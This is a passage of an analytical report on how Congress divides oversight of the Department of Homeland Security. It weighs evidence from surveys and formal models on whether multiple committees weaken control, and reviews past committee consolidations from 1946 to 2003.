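Divided oversight also gave the department conflicting instructions, an effect that work-years do not measure. Janet Hale, the department's first under secretary for management, told Federal News Network that one committee would tell the department to go right and another would tell it to go left. The department then made its own decision and defended it, and Congress never settled the disagreement. Michael Chertoff, secretary from 2005 to 2009, said in an interview for the Sunnylands-Aspen task force that when instructions conflict, the department probably ignores both sets and "does what it wants to do".

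Former officials describe the department as both worn down by its overseers and able to disregard them. Both can be true, because answering questions takes time even when the questions have no effect on policy. But the department's ability to disregard its overseers mainly hurts Congress. Slade Gorton, a former senator who served on the 9/11 Commission, argued that Congress had handed power to the administration by splitting its own authority. Political scientists have since tested this argument on many agencies.

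Divided oversight may weaken the secretary too. Each major agency within DHS has its own partly independent staff for dealing with Congress. According to the Atlantic Council, this lets agency heads go to the committees they know best and block changes the secretary wants. That makes it harder to meet the 9/11 Commission's goal of holding one secretary accountable for the whole department.

The House Homeland Security Committee lost standing as well. Loretta Sanchez, a California Democrat who served on it, recalled that its early members included appropriators and the chairs of other committees. They left once it was clear that the committee would not get the most important subjects, and first-term members took many of their places. This left the committee with the widest view of DHS with fewer members senior enough to press for changes.

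### A department without an authorising law

Congress routinely passes laws that set the Defense Department's priorities and powers, but it passed no such comprehensive law for DHS between the Homeland Security Act of 2002 and the Atlantic Council's report in December 2020. It has continued to legislate for the department in pieces. On 13 July 2026 the House passed ten separate homeland security bills, including one on airport screening and one on the department's intelligence office, according to Ripon Advance's *Garbarino, Evans applaud House passage of their homeland security bills* (2026). DiMolfetta's *A plan to dismantle DHS is moving from idea to legislation* (2026) reported in June that Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, plans a bill that would break DHS into standalone agencies.

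Agencies can run without an authorising law because appropriators still fund them, but they lack a regular chance to change the rules they work under. Thad Allen, who led the Coast Guard for four years, told the Sunnylands-Aspen task force that Congress passed no authorisation act for it in that time. He received a budget every year but had no bill in which to seek changes to the law on oil spills or vessel safety.

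Divided jurisdiction is part of the reason, since no committee can write a bill for the whole department alone. The Atlantic Council added that committees sometimes make a bill narrower than the problem requires, so that no other committee can claim a referral. Nobody counts the provisions left out this way, so the effect goes unmeasured.

Divided oversight is only one of the obstacles to reauthorising DHS. In 2017 McCaul, as chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, persuaded the seven other House committees with jurisdiction to agree that Congress should reauthorise the department regularly. His committee then approved a bill unanimously, according to Defense Daily's *Homeland Security Committee Approves First DHS Reauthorization Bill*, but it did not become law. The Daily Signal, a Heritage Foundation news site, blamed the fifteen-year delay before that bill largely on divided oversight,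 but the House committees had reached their agreement without any of them giving up jurisdiction. The Sunnylands-Aspen task force noted that by some estimates the government spends about $400 billion a year without current authorisation. The whole DHS budget, around $65 billion in 2017, was only about a sixth of that, so most of the unauthorised spending belongs to other departments, many with simpler oversight.

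Funding offers a partial test of what consolidation achieves, because Congress consolidated it in 2003, when each chamber's Appropriations Committee set up a single subcommittee for DHS. For several years the department's funding act was among the first that Congress passed. Since the 2010 fiscal year, however, it has passed on its own only twice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lapses in DHS Appropriations*, both times because of a dispute over immigration and border security. In 2026 a lapse in the department's funding lasted 76 days, according to Republicans on the House Homeland Security Committee.

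Having one panel in each chamber has not helped Congress fund the department on time when the parties disagree about immigration. It may even have made these disputes more damaging, since airport screening and disaster relief are now funded in the same bill as border enforcement. Simpler jurisdiction would remove one obstacle to an authorising law, but the immigration dispute would remain.

### Has it made the country less safe?

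The Sunnylands-Aspen task force made the strongest claim about harm, arguing in 2013 that divided jurisdiction had left the United States more exposed to biological weapons, cyberattacks, and unscreened small boats and aircraft.

Its best example concerns biological weapons. The government kept a list of 75 dangerous agents, although experts thought only about a dozen needed the closest attention. Bob Graham, a former Florida senator who had chaired a commission on weapons of mass destruction, wanted a law to rank them. He said Congress failed to pass one because different committees oversaw DHS and the Department of Health and Human Services, and each preferred to give control to the department it oversaw. His account suggests that committee boundaries can affect what a law says as well as how quickly it passes. However, he was a frustrated supporter of the law, and the account includes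 no reply from the committees he blamed.

Seven committees claimed some jurisdiction over cybersecurity, and in 2012 the House had four competing bills. The Homeland Security Committee's version would have given DHS regulatory authority, while those from the Intelligence, Oversight and Science committees placed authority elsewhere. None passed both chambers. The House passed the Intelligence Committee's bill again in April 2013, and the Senate refused to vote on it. The task force treated this as a jurisdictional failure, but according to a press article cited in its notes, senators objected on privacy grounds. A clearer example, from the Atlantic Council, is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which took almost ten years to create even though there was broad agreement that DHS needed it. The agency opened in November 2018.

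Small boats are the weakest example of the cost of divided oversight. Allen spent years promoting rules on identification devices for the boats and licences for their operators, and found that the number of committees involved made a law very hard to write. But Allen also said there "hasn't been an appetite" for the subject, so Congress might have ignored it however oversight was organized.

The task force did not link divided oversight to an attack or a failed emergency response in any of these cases. It openly used its members' experience as evidence, and 37 of its 55 notes refer to interviews with them. The members included Chertoff, Allen and the 9/11 Commission's two leaders, who had already asked Congress to consolidate oversight. The workload figures came from DHS, which would gain from having fewer overseers. Peter King, who called the arrangement "disgraceful", chaired the committee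 that would have gained jurisdiction.

Defenders of divided oversight also had their own interests. Lamar Smith, chair of the House Judiciary Committee, defended the system in 2011 as "purposeful redundancy". He argued that it made sense for several committees to oversee immigration policy because the Justice and State departments also enforce it. He did not point to anything the extra committees had caught, which would have been the best evidence for redundancy. Neither side has compared DHS's performance under close and loose oversight, so the claim about safety remains plausible but unproven.

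### The intelligence office and Portland

Dividing oversight among too many committees can also leave some subjects with no oversight. Good Authority calls this "underlap", which occurs when no committee has authority over a subject or none recognises that it does. Its example is the department's Office of Intelligence and Analysis, which in 2020 sent intelligence reports about journalists to law enforcement officers deployed in Portland, Oregon. Good Authority wrote that Congress provided little oversight of this, and warned that such gaps leave DHS open to abuses of power.

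The example does not fit the definition neatly. The office answers to the Intelligence and Homeland Security committees in both chambers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House panel approves slate of DHS intelligence reform bills* (2026). Both Senate committees hold confirmation hearings for nominees to lead it. The committees therefore had authority to investigate, but it is unclear whether each left the work to the other. Good Authority covers the episode in one sentence and does not describe what any committee did or failed to do. Party loyalty could also explain any inaction, at least in the Senate, which the president's party controlled in 2020.

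Congress has since given the office plenty of attention. The office has shrunk from about 1,000 employees in early 2025 to around 550. In November 2025, Nextgov/FCW reported that the House Intelligence Committee was privately considering a measure to curtail it significantly. The House Homeland Security Committee meanwhile wrote its own bills. The one the House passed in July 2026 would reorganise how the office works with law enforcement, the part of its job that caused the trouble in Portland.

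## Do more overseers mean weaker control?

If Slade Gorton was right that divided oversight of DHS handed power to the administration, other agencies overseen by many committees should also answer less to Congress and more to the White House. Political scientists have found signs of this pattern but disagree about its cause. The disagreement matters because merging committees would address only some of the possible causes.

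### Asking the officials

Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014), in *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, put the question to federal executives, whom Congress and the White House both try to steer. In 2007 and 2008 they tried to survey every executive who ran a programme, both political appointees and career staff. Of 6,690 people, 2,225 (one in three) replied, from 128 agencies and bureaus.

Each official rated how much influence various groups had over the agency's policy decisions. The researchers subtracted the rating for congressional committees from the rating for the White House, giving a possible range from −4 (Congress dominates completely) to +4 (the White House dominates completely).

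They also needed to know how many committees oversaw each agency, which Congress has had trouble counting. In 1993 a joint committee studying the organisation of Congress tried three methods: telephoning the agencies, checking which committees had called their officials as witnesses, and tracing bill referrals. Clinton and colleagues asked the officials how many committees actively oversaw their agency, with six possible answers ranging from none to nine or more. The most common answer was three or four. DHS had one of the highest averages, equivalent to seven or eight committees, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics had one of the lowest, at one or two. The DHS figure is well below the twenty full committees that the Atlantic Council counted, because any one official deals with only some of them.

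Across 95 agencies, officials saw Congress as less influential relative to the White House where there were more committees. The number of committees was grouped into bands, such as one or two and three or four, and each step up a band went with a shift of 0.22 points towards the White House. Going from no committees to nine or more went with a shift of about one point. That is the difference between an official who thinks both branches have "a good bit" of influence and one who thinks the White House has "a good bit" and Congress only "some".

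This effect is noticeable but not large. The estimate's standard error is 0.11, so the data are compatible with almost no effect or with one twice as big. Among officials within the same agency, the shift was only about 0.07 per band. That comparison removes whatever is peculiar to the agency, so part of the larger figure may reflect the sort of agency that attracts many committees. But one official's guess about the number of committees is less reliable than an average of fourteen guesses, and unreliable measurements tend to shrink an estimate, so 0.07 may be too low. The true effect could easily lie between the two estimates.

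An agency's legal form mattered more. Independent commissions such as the Federal Trade Commission, whose members presidents could not then dismiss at will, scored 0.78 points closer to Congress than other agencies. That gap is about three and a half times the difference between one band of committees and the next.

The researchers thought it unlikely that the causation ran the other way, with more committees overseeing an agency because a president had taken control of it. Chamber rules largely fix jurisdiction in the short term, and nothing suggested that this Congress had redrawn it in response to the president. Officials who reported growing White House involvement did not report more committees either. Agencies that carried out President Bush's priorities did have slightly more committees, but the main comparison already adjusted for whether an agency did so and for the number of policy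 areas it covered.

The harder problem is that the study relies entirely on perceptions. The same person reported the number of committees and rated their influence, so an official worn down by many overseers might also be inclined to call them ineffective. Clinton and colleagues answer that officials who confuse activity with influence would make the opposite mistake, crediting busy committees with more power. Both biases are possible, and we can't tell from the survey which is stronger.

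The score is also the difference between the White House's influence and Congress's, so it rises if the White House gains influence even when Congress has lost none. It comes from a single period, when a Democratic Congress faced a Republican president, and the pattern might differ when the majority in Congress agrees with the president.

The study's most important limitation is that it relies on officials' reports of who had influence, which don't show whether agencies with many overseers made fewer mistakes or broke the law less often. The study found a modest effect that supports Gorton's claim about power, but it did not test whether the public was better served.

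### How an extra committee can protect an agency

The best-known explanation is that each additional committee is another group that must consent before Congress can overrule an agency. John Ferejohn and Charles Shipan made an early version of this argument in 1989. According to Wikisum's *Congressional influence on administrative agencies*, an archived set of student notes, they observed that an agency might not fear legislation if its own committee is sympathetic, even while the committee's members make speeches demanding change. Hammond and Knott's *Who Controls the Bureaucracy?* (1996) extended this kind of reasoning to a model with several institutions.

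Suppose an agency can set its policy anywhere on a line from 0 (very lax) to 10 (very strict). Each committee has a preferred point and likes a policy less the further it is from that point. Congress can change the policy only by passing a law, and every committee with jurisdiction has to agree to the bill.

Suppose an agency wants to set policy at 9, while the two committees that oversee it prefer 4 and 6. If the agency chooses 9, both committees would pass a law to lower it. If it chooses 6, the committee that prefers 4 would still want a lower number, but the other would block any bill. The same deadlock protects every position from 4 to 6, because any change that pleases one committee displeases the other. The agency therefore chooses 6, the closest it can get to 9 without being overruled.

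If a third committee that prefers 9 gains jurisdiction, it will block any bill that lowers the policy, so the safe range becomes 4 to 9 and the agency gets everything it wanted. A third committee at 5 would change nothing, because adding a committee matters only if it increases the distance between the most extreme ones.

| Whose consent a new law needs | Positions safe from a new law | What an agency that wants 9 can get |
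|---|---|---|
| Committees at 4 and 6 | 4 to 6 | 6 |
| Committees at 4, 5 and 6 | 4 to 6 | 6 |
| Committees at 4, 6 and 9 | 4 to 9 | 9 |
| Committees at 4 and 6, and a president at 9 | 4 to 9 | 9 |
| A floor majority at 5, with no committee able to block | 5 only | 5 |

In the row with the president, adding a committee at 9 makes no difference. A president who prefers 9 can already protect the agency by vetoing any bill that lowers the policy, and the veto holds unless two-thirds of both chambers vote to override it.

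This was roughly the situation in 2007 and 2008. When Clinton and colleagues placed the president, agencies and committees on one ideological scale, Bush was more conservative than all the agencies and committees on it. If the White House pushed an agency to the right, Bush could protect the change with his veto, so under the model extra committees should have made little difference. Yet officials reported that the White House had more influence where there were more committees.

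The researchers also tested disagreement directly, using 30 agencies whose officials had named the committees they dealt with, an average of eleven per agency. They estimated each committee's position from its members' votes and measured how far apart the committees were. The spread had no detectable effect on influence, while the number of committees still did. They call this test speculative, with good reason, because 25 of the 30 agencies had at least one committee on each side of the agency's own position, which left few united sets of overseers for comparison. Still, the result counts slightly against the idea that disagreement is what weakens Congress.

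### When a committee cannot block a bill

The example also assumes that each committee has a veto, but in practice many don't. In the House, a secondary committee can no longer hold a bill once the Speaker's deadline passes, so its power is mostly to delay and amend. Party leaders can also skip committees, such as by bringing a bill straight to the floor or adding a provision to a must-pass spending bill. The Senate rarely sends a bill to more than one committee, but a minority of senators can block a bill on the floor by refusing to end debate.

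Shipan later compared a system in which a committee can block bills with one in which it cannot. Without blocking, according to Wikisum's *Regulatory regimes, agency actions and the conditional nature of political influence*, the full chamber amends every bill to match its own preference, so it gets the policy it prefers whatever the agency wanted (the last row of the table). Strong leaders who bypass committees can thus undo much of the protection that fragmentation gives an agency.

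Shared jurisdiction seems to lower a bill's chances without blocking it entirely. *Executive Policymaking Coalitions, Veto Activation, and Collective Action Problems* (Napolio, 2025) cites several studies which found that House bills sent to more than one committee are less likely to reach the floor. But the bill that became a 2018 law supporting DHS's campaign against human trafficking went to two House committees, Homeland Security and Judiciary, and still passed.

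Napolio tests whether agencies take advantage of this. When two agencies issue a regulation together, a bill to overturn it will normally go to both agencies' committees. Officials who want to protect their policies from Congress therefore have reason to choose partners whose committees disagree with their own. Napolio examined 32 agencies (496 possible pairs) over 24 years and six presidential administrations, and found that agencies did form these partnerships when this helped them exploit division among their overseers.

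This evidence is useful because it shows what agencies did, whereas the 2014 study relied on what officials thought. Overlapping work could also explain the pattern, since it leads agencies to write rules together, and rules that cover a wider range of subjects are likely to involve more varied committees. Still, the evidence suggests that agencies can create some of the fragmentation in their oversight. If a chamber consolidated its committees, agencies would have fewer divisions to exploit.

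### Waiting for another committee to look

Committees can also fail to control an agency when they agree about what it should do. *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard, 2009) shows how, using a model in which two committees want the same project done cheaply. Only the agency knows how much of the cost it could avoid. Either committee can pay for an investigation that might reveal this, and whatever one committee learns, the other learns too, since hearings and reports are mostly public.

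Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Agriculture and Intelligence committees both want to know whether customs officers are checking food imports properly. The answer is worth 10 units to each committee, and an investigation has an even chance of finding it, so an investigation is worth 5 to each committee and 10 to the two together. If it costs 7, neither committee will investigate, but a single committee responsible for both subjects would, because it would count the full 10.

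If an investigation cost only 4, one committee would investigate and the other would not. A second investigation would raise the chance of an answer from 50 to 75 per cent, which is worth 2.5 to each committee and 5 to both. Congress as a whole would gain more than the cost of 4, but the second committee would not investigate because its own gain would be only 2.5.

Gailmard found that better investigative methods can make this worse, because the more one committee is likely to find, the less reason the other has to look. But at some costs, the model predicts that the committees do as much oversight as they jointly want. A committee may also gain something it does not have to share, such as publicity for exposing waste, which gives it a reason to act alone.

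Publicity might explain why DHS officials complained of too many hearings, when free-riding should produce too few. Members have more reason to question a secretary on television than to spend months on procurement records whose lessons every other committee can use without doing the work. An agency can then face many public hearings but little detailed investigation. This explanation goes beyond Gailmard's model, but other work also suggests that attention follows incentives. *Designing Executive Agencies for Congressional Influence* (Feinstein, 2019) uses committee hearing records to show that agencies whose leaders need Senate confirmation receive more attention. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin and Moore, 2023) summarises research that traces investigations to institutional, individual, policy and partisan incentives.

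Free-riding fits the 2014 survey better than the veto model does, because it depends on the number of committees and doesn't require them to disagree. It also makes a stronger case for consolidation. If each committee is waiting for another to act, giving one committee the whole job removes that reason for inaction, whereas merging committees that only disagree might just move the disagreement into the merged committee.

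### The case for several overseers

Engineers put backup systems in aircraft in case one part fails, and the political scientist Martin Landau applied the same reasoning to government in 1969. Jonathan Bendor developed the argument in a 1985 book on redundancy in government. Robert Byrd's defence of rival committees in the 2004 Senate debate rested on the same idea.

If one committee has a 60 per cent chance of noticing a serious problem, two committees working separately have an 84 per cent chance between them, and three have 94 per cent. These gains depend on the committees working separately. Committees that learn about an agency from the same newspaper reports will miss the same things. And if each does less because the others exist, as Gailmard's committees do, the benefit can disappear. Three committees that each have a 30 per cent chance of noticing the problem will catch it 66 per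 cent of the time, only slightly better than one committee with a 60 per cent chance, and at 25 per cent each they do slightly worse than that one committee.

Committees may still differ in useful ways. Clinton and colleagues, drawing on Joel Aberbach and others, acknowledge that committees can examine separate aspects of an agency's performance and keep their own networks of informants. The Senate Finance Committee knew importers and the Commerce Committee knew aviation, while a single homeland security committee might have heard mostly from security officials. Overlap is most valuable when committees have different sources, which is also when they are most likely to disagree.

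Several committees are also harder for an industry to win over than one. When a single committee oversees a subject, companies know whose friendship they need, and critics of the old Joint Committee on Atomic Energy made that complaint about nuclear power. But the argument applies only to scrutiny. An industry has to win over every committee that might ask awkward questions, but it may need only one to stop a new law. Fragmentation can therefore make it easier to expose a company's behaviour and harder to do anything about it.

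The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Influence and Control* (2021) distinguishes the tools Congress can use without a new law from those that need the agreement of both chambers and the president. A committee can issue a subpoena and the Senate can reject a nominee without a bill, and both actions have legal consequences. Other tools, such as a House resolution asking the executive branch for information, are not binding. Informal pressure also matters because, as Gailmard points out, officials work hard to avoid public embarrassment, which damages their authority over their own staff and their dealings with other agencies.

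The veto model leaves all of this out. A committee at 4 that cannot get a bill past the committee at 9 can still call the agency's head to a hearing every month. According to the law review article *Congress in the Administrative State*, such hearings significantly affect what agencies do, though the article also argues that Congress is poorly designed to provide them. Good Authority cites a study in which lawmakers who strongly opposed an agency's proposal used oversight procedures to slow it down. So additional committees can put real pressure on an agency, at least by delaying its proposals.

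### Pressure in whose interest?

A committee that can influence an agency on its own will not necessarily push it to obey the law. DeShazo and Freeman (2003), in *The Congressional Competition for Control of Delegated Power*, reject the usual assumption that oversight committees enforce the wishes of the majority that passed a statute. In their account, committee members compete for control of agencies, both with each other and with the majorities that wrote the laws, and sometimes use oversight to defeat what those majorities wanted.

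DeShazo and Freeman use the term "sub-majoritarian difficulty" for the problem that an agency may follow a small group in Congress against the instructions of the whole. They supported the argument with a test of decisions by the Fish and Wildlife Service, which protects endangered species. National protections for species can be costly in particular places, and committee members from those places have a strong reason to ask the agency to enforce the law less strictly there. DeShazo and Freeman argue that this can create local exceptions to laws that Congress meant to apply everywhere.

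Individual committees can have plenty of influence even when Congress as a whole has little. For example, a member may get a preparedness grant for a home state from a department that ignores the same member's views on national strategy. Clinton and colleagues make a similar distinction between benefits for a district and the general direction of policy. In their survey, agencies with more staff in field offices leaned less towards the White House, presumably because local members of Congress had influence over those offices.

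DeShazo and Freeman warn about giving power to any one committee, so their argument does not plainly favour consolidation. A committee with sole jurisdiction could push an agency away from the law, with nobody else in a position to object. Several committees could check each other, or each could extract its own exceptions. Which of these happens probably depends on whether they want the same exceptions.

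Hydroelectric dam licensing is a better-documented case of many overseers, although the extra ones were agencies, not committees. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission licenses private dams and must weigh power generation against damage to rivers. When a licence is due for renewal, federal and state fish and wildlife agencies send the commission recommendations, which it can accept or reject. *Testing theories of agency behavior* (2001) covers 933 recommendations for 72 projects relicensed between 1980 and 1996. The Electric Consumers Protection Act of 1986 substantially changed how the commission ruled on them, while the arrival of the Clinton administration had a mixed effect.

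The wildlife agencies gave the commission expertise that it lacked as a power regulator, which is the benefit supporters of overlap hope for. But there was no guarantee that the commission would act on their recommendations, and its behaviour changed most clearly after Congress legislated. The statute also changed its behaviour more consistently than a new president did, so Congress gives up an effective way to influence an agency if it cannot pass laws about it.

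### Writing laws and finding things out

The evidence is clearest when legislation and investigation are considered separately. Extra committees weaken Congress when it needs to act as one body, to pass a law or settle which of two instructions an agency should follow. The damage is greatest when the committees want different things and party leaders will not set deadlines or bypass them. DHS, which has conflicting instructions and no authorisation law, fits this description.

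Extra committees help when each can act without the others and has its own sources and reasons to investigate. These conditions are hard to meet, though they are more likely to hold for dramatic subjects than dull ones, because a committee can expect credit for exposing a scandal and little for reviewing accounts. On dull subjects the free-riding argument is stronger, and one committee with clear responsibility will probably do more than five that share it. Nobody has measured how many problems fragmented oversight catches that a single committee would miss, so the choice depends partly on whether it seems worse for Congress to notice a problem but be unable to legislate, or never to notice it.

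Congress can organize legislation and investigation differently. House and Senate committees can already investigate more widely than they can legislate, so a chamber could send bills about a department to one committee and let others hold hearings. This is closer to the looser of the 9/11 Commission's two wordings, a "principal" point of oversight. The department would still receive letters and summonses from many committees, though responding to them took little staff time for DHS as a whole. If those letters conflicted, one committee in each chamber could write a bill to settle the matter.

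## Which committee consolidations have succeeded?

Congress has to take bills away from the committees that now handle them if it wants to send all the bills on a subject to one committee in each chamber. It has done this a few times since the Second World War, but more often it has studied the idea and made no change. The Congressional Research Service's *Reorganization of the Senate* (2003) covers ten Senate reform efforts between 1945 and 1995. Only two, in 1946 and 1977, redrew committee boundaries on a large scale, though some of the others never tried to.

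A consolidation can change the rules but little in practice, so the same three tests apply to every case here: whether the committee that gained the subject still has it, whether it regularly produces laws, and whether fewer panels compete for the subject than before. The benchmark is defence, where the House and Senate Armed Services committees each write a yearly National Defense Authorization Act, a single bill covering the whole department's policies and powers. DHS has had no comparable bill since 2002.

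Even defence bills can meet opposition that has nothing to do with committee jurisdiction. On 14 July 2026 Senate Democrats blocked that year's bill over the war in Iran. It won a procedural vote by 50 to 46 but needed 60 votes to advance (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate Democrats block $1.15 trillion defense bill over Iran war objections*). Eight days later the House passed its own version by 216 to 212. Most Democrats voted no because of the war, and House Republicans planned to attach a voter identification bill that had already stalled in the Senate (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The Armed Services committees could write a bill and bring it to both chambers, but they could not settle a disagreement about the war.

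### The military committees, 1946

In 1945 the House had 48 standing committees and the Senate had 33. Many did very little. *The Operation of the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946* (Galloway, 1951) quotes a description of them as "ornamental barnacles on the ship of state". The federal government had grown enormously under Franklin Roosevelt, and both scholars and members thought Congress had failed to keep up. A joint committee of twelve, split evenly between the chambers and the parties, held 39 hearings and reported in March 1946.

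Senator Robert La Follette of Wisconsin, who chaired the Joint Committee on the Organization of Congress, told the Senate that committees had acquired their subjects partly from their names and partly by accident. A committee could gain a whole new field because it had happened to handle the first bill in it. David King described the same process fifty years later in *Turf Wars*. La Follette hoped to prevent future disputes by writing each committee's subjects into the rules of both chambers.

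The Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946 successfully consolidated congressional committees, mostly by merging whole committees instead of trading parts of their jurisdictions. Military Affairs and Naval Affairs became Armed Services in both chambers. In the House, the four committees on flood control, public buildings, rivers and roads became Public Works. The act left the House with 19 standing committees and the Senate with 15.

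The order of events matters for the comparison with DHS because Congress merged its military committees before it unified the armed forces. In February 1947, the new committees were already in place, and the Senate was still deciding which of them should receive the unification bill. By contrast, Congress created DHS first and asked the committees to adjust afterwards.

The Act eliminated 47 committee chairs in 1946 and gave members several benefits in return. Their pay rose from $10,000 to $12,500 after a ten-year freeze, with another $2,500 for expenses. They could also join the federal pension scheme, which had caused a public outcry when the House tried it in 1942, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reorganization of the House of Representatives* (2003). Each committee could hire four professional staff. Until then, the committees of both chambers had together employed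 only 356 people, mostly clerks and janitors, according to the U.S. Senate's *A Modern Streamlined Institution*.

Members also softened the plan before they passed it. The joint committee had wanted a Veterans' Affairs Committee in each chamber, but senators dropped theirs, and the Finance Committee kept veterans' pensions. The bill waited in the House for weeks while members negotiated. President Truman signed it on 2 August 1946, which *The Decision of 1946*, a law review article, gives as the last day of that Congress. The new committees began work in January 1947, after Republicans had won both chambers from the Democrats. Members had voted on the plan without knowing who would chair the committees, which may have made the vote easier.

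Four years later, Galloway found the new structure intact after each party had controlled one Congress. Open fights over bills had almost stopped in the House, though senators still quarrelled about referrals. The cut in the number of panels was smaller than it looked, because Congress had 131 standing subcommittees in both 1945 and 1950, with many moving from the House to the Senate. Counting committees and subcommittees together, the House went from 145 panels to 84, while the Senate went from 67 to 81.

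The merger gave defence one clear lead committee in each chamber, but here too other committees shared the work. Galloway cites an estimate by the political scientist Harold Lasswell that at least two-thirds of the Senate's fifteen committees regularly dealt with some part of national security. The Senate's lead committee soon began to investigate, setting up a "Watchdog Committee" in 1948 and a Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee under Lyndon Johnson in 1950. According to the National Archives, that subcommittee did most of the committee's investigative work until the mid-1970s.

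In 1970, while debating a mostly procedural bill, senators finally created a Veterans' Affairs Committee and gave it subjects from three other committees. This makes it the nearest precedent for what the 9/11 Commission wanted for DHS. The committee survived proposals in 1977 and 1983 to divide it up or fold it into Armed Services. Veterans live in every state and have strong associations, so senators had good reason to give them a committee. Nobody lobbies Congress in the same way for homeland security as a whole.

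### The Senate reorganisation of 1977

By 1976 the Senate had 31 committees, including select and joint committees. A temporary committee with six members from each party, led by Adlai Stevenson of Illinois, proposed cutting the total to 15. Stevenson introduced the plan on 4 January 1977, in the first days of a new Congress. The Rules Committee approved an amended version three weeks later, and the Senate passed it on 4 February by 89 votes to 1.

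By then, senators had reduced Stevenson's plan from cutting sixteen committees to cutting six. The Rules Committee restored the panels on veterans, small business and ethics, along with the joint committees on economics and taxation. The full Senate then kept the Aging Committee and gave the Nutrition Committee another year. It closed the committees on space, the District of Columbia, and the post office and civil service, and three joint committees, including the one on atomic energy.

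One explanation is that the surviving committees had supporters around the country who would have objected to their abolition, whereas residents of the District of Columbia elect no senators. The post office committee doesn't fit this explanation very well, since postal workers are numerous and organised, yet the Senate voted down an attempt to save their committee.

The new Energy and Natural Resources Committee built on the old Interior Committee and gained naval oil reserves from Armed Services, water power from Public Works and a share of the atomic energy committee's work. Bolling had failed to get a similar energy committee through the House three years earlier. Stevenson had less success with the environment and transport, where the Rules Committee left most of the old divisions in place. Commerce kept marine fisheries, Agriculture kept pesticides, and Banking kept city buses and trains.

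The resolution offered most senators some benefit, so those who lost jurisdiction over a subject could still gain overall. It barred anyone from chairing more than one full committee at a time, which opened positions to junior members. It also gave the minority party the right to a third of each committee's staff budget, and a few senators kept extra seats under "grandfather" rights.

The Rules Committee also deleted a clause Stevenson wanted that would have let party leaders propose temporary committees, with power to write laws, for "complex or new subjects" that cut across the permanent committees. It feared that such committees would proliferate. With that clause, Senate leaders in 2003 could have proposed a lawmaking committee on homeland security without first agreeing on what Commerce, Finance and Judiciary would keep permanently.

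The Energy Committee still exists, but it has no yearly act comparable to the defence authorisation act. The limits on how many committees a senator could join weakened quickly. In 1984 another temporary committee, led by Dan Quayle of Indiana, counted some 55 exceptions. The Senate also showed little interest in another reorganisation. Two former senators recommended 12 or 13 standing committees in 1983, and their proposal got a single hearing. Quayle introduced his committee's plan on 3 January 1985, but the Senate never acted on it.

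### Intelligence committees without the money

The Senate set up its intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977, after investigations exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies. Both committees have lasted. Stevenson's plan would have abolished every select, special and joint committee in the Senate except the intelligence committee.

The two committees write authorisation bills, but the Appropriations committees kept control of the money. In 2004 even the total intelligence budget was secret, and Congress appropriated it to the secretary of defense. The 9/11 Commission wanted the total published and the money appropriated to a new intelligence director. It judged that the two committees "lack the power, influence, and sustained capability" to do their job.

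Under this arrangement, an agency that dislikes an instruction from the intelligence committee can take its case to appropriators, who see intelligence as one part of a very large defence bill. The intelligence committee can hold hearings, but it can't cut a programme's budget by itself.

Earlier reformers disagreed about how to fix the problem, and the Senate adopted neither of their proposals. The two former senators who reported in 1983 proposed breaking up the Senate committee and dividing its work among Appropriations, Armed Services and Foreign Relations. In 1984, Quayle's committee recommended one joint committee for both chambers, an option the 9/11 Commission also offered twenty years later.

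The intelligence committees therefore pass the first test, since they have kept their subject for about fifty years. They do poorly on the third because they work alongside older committees that kept the most powerful tool.

### Banks, brokers and insurers, 2001

On 3 January 2001 the House moved jurisdiction over securities and insurance from its Commerce Committee to its Banking Committee, which became the Financial Services Committee. The vote was 215 to 206, according to Bloomberg News' *House OKs Shift of Securities Oversight to Banking Panel* (2001). A 1999 law had made it easier for banks, brokers and insurers to combine, as they had at Citigroup. David Dreier, the California Republican who promoted the committee change, said this made having a single committee more important.

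Lobbyists for all three industries agreed that one committee with all the expertise would make it easier to educate Congress on complicated subjects. Their support made the 2001 transfer easier, whereas importers and customs brokers fought in 2004 to keep customs with the Senate Finance Committee. But a single expert committee is also easier to lobby, and Democrats said the 2001 change would weaken protection for investors. Edolphus Towns of New York, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that was losing jurisdiction over securities, said the Banking Committee's expertise in the field amounted to "none, zippo, none".

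The rivalry over committee chairs probably explains the creation of the Financial Services Committee better than the economics does. The Commerce chair had just retired, and Republican term limits had forced out the Banking chair, so the person with the most to lose was already gone. Two Republicans, Michael Oxley of Ohio and Billy Tauzin of Louisiana, both wanted to chair Commerce. According to Insurance Journal (2001), the purpose of the new committee was to end their fight. Tauzin became chair of Commerce, and Oxley became chair of Financial Services, which took over the subjects that Commerce lost.

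Dreier's change was one paragraph in the resolution that sets all the House's rules on the first day of a Congress. To stop it, a Republican on Commerce would have had to vote against the whole package and against the party. This probably mattered, because the margin was nine votes.

The Commerce Committee, renamed Energy and Commerce, kept quite a lot of its jurisdiction. The House Financial Services Committee's *Report on the Activity of the Committee on Financial Services* (2003) reprints a memorandum in which Oxley and Tauzin agreed, two weeks after the vote, that Energy and Commerce would keep electronic commerce and the setting of accounting standards. Dreier had already told the House that Energy and Commerce would also keep consumer protection and health insurance, and that the Agriculture Committee would keep commodity exchanges.

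The memorandum gave fraud under the securities laws to one committee and accounting standards to the other. Within a year, Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal that involved both subjects. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX)* lists Financial Services as the committee with jurisdiction over it. The division did not stop Congress from acting, though a scandal of that size would have pushed almost any committee to act.

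### One funding bill for homeland security, 2003

Homeland security had one real committee consolidation, which was complete before most of the department's agencies had moved in. On 29 January 2003, five days after DHS opened, House Appropriations Committee chair Bill Young of Florida announced a new subcommittee for the department. The Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations Subcommittee Structure* (2019) calls the change one of the most extensive reorganisations of the Appropriations committees since the 1920s, because it affected eight existing subcommittees. The Senate soon did the same.

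An earlier edition of *Appropriations Subcommittee Structure* reports that both chambers merged their transportation and Treasury subcommittees to make room for the homeland security subcommittee, which left the total number unchanged. Members who lost an agency could still vote on the homeland security bill in the full Appropriations Committee. Asking the Finance Committee to give up customs was very different, because most of its members had no seat on the committee that would receive it.

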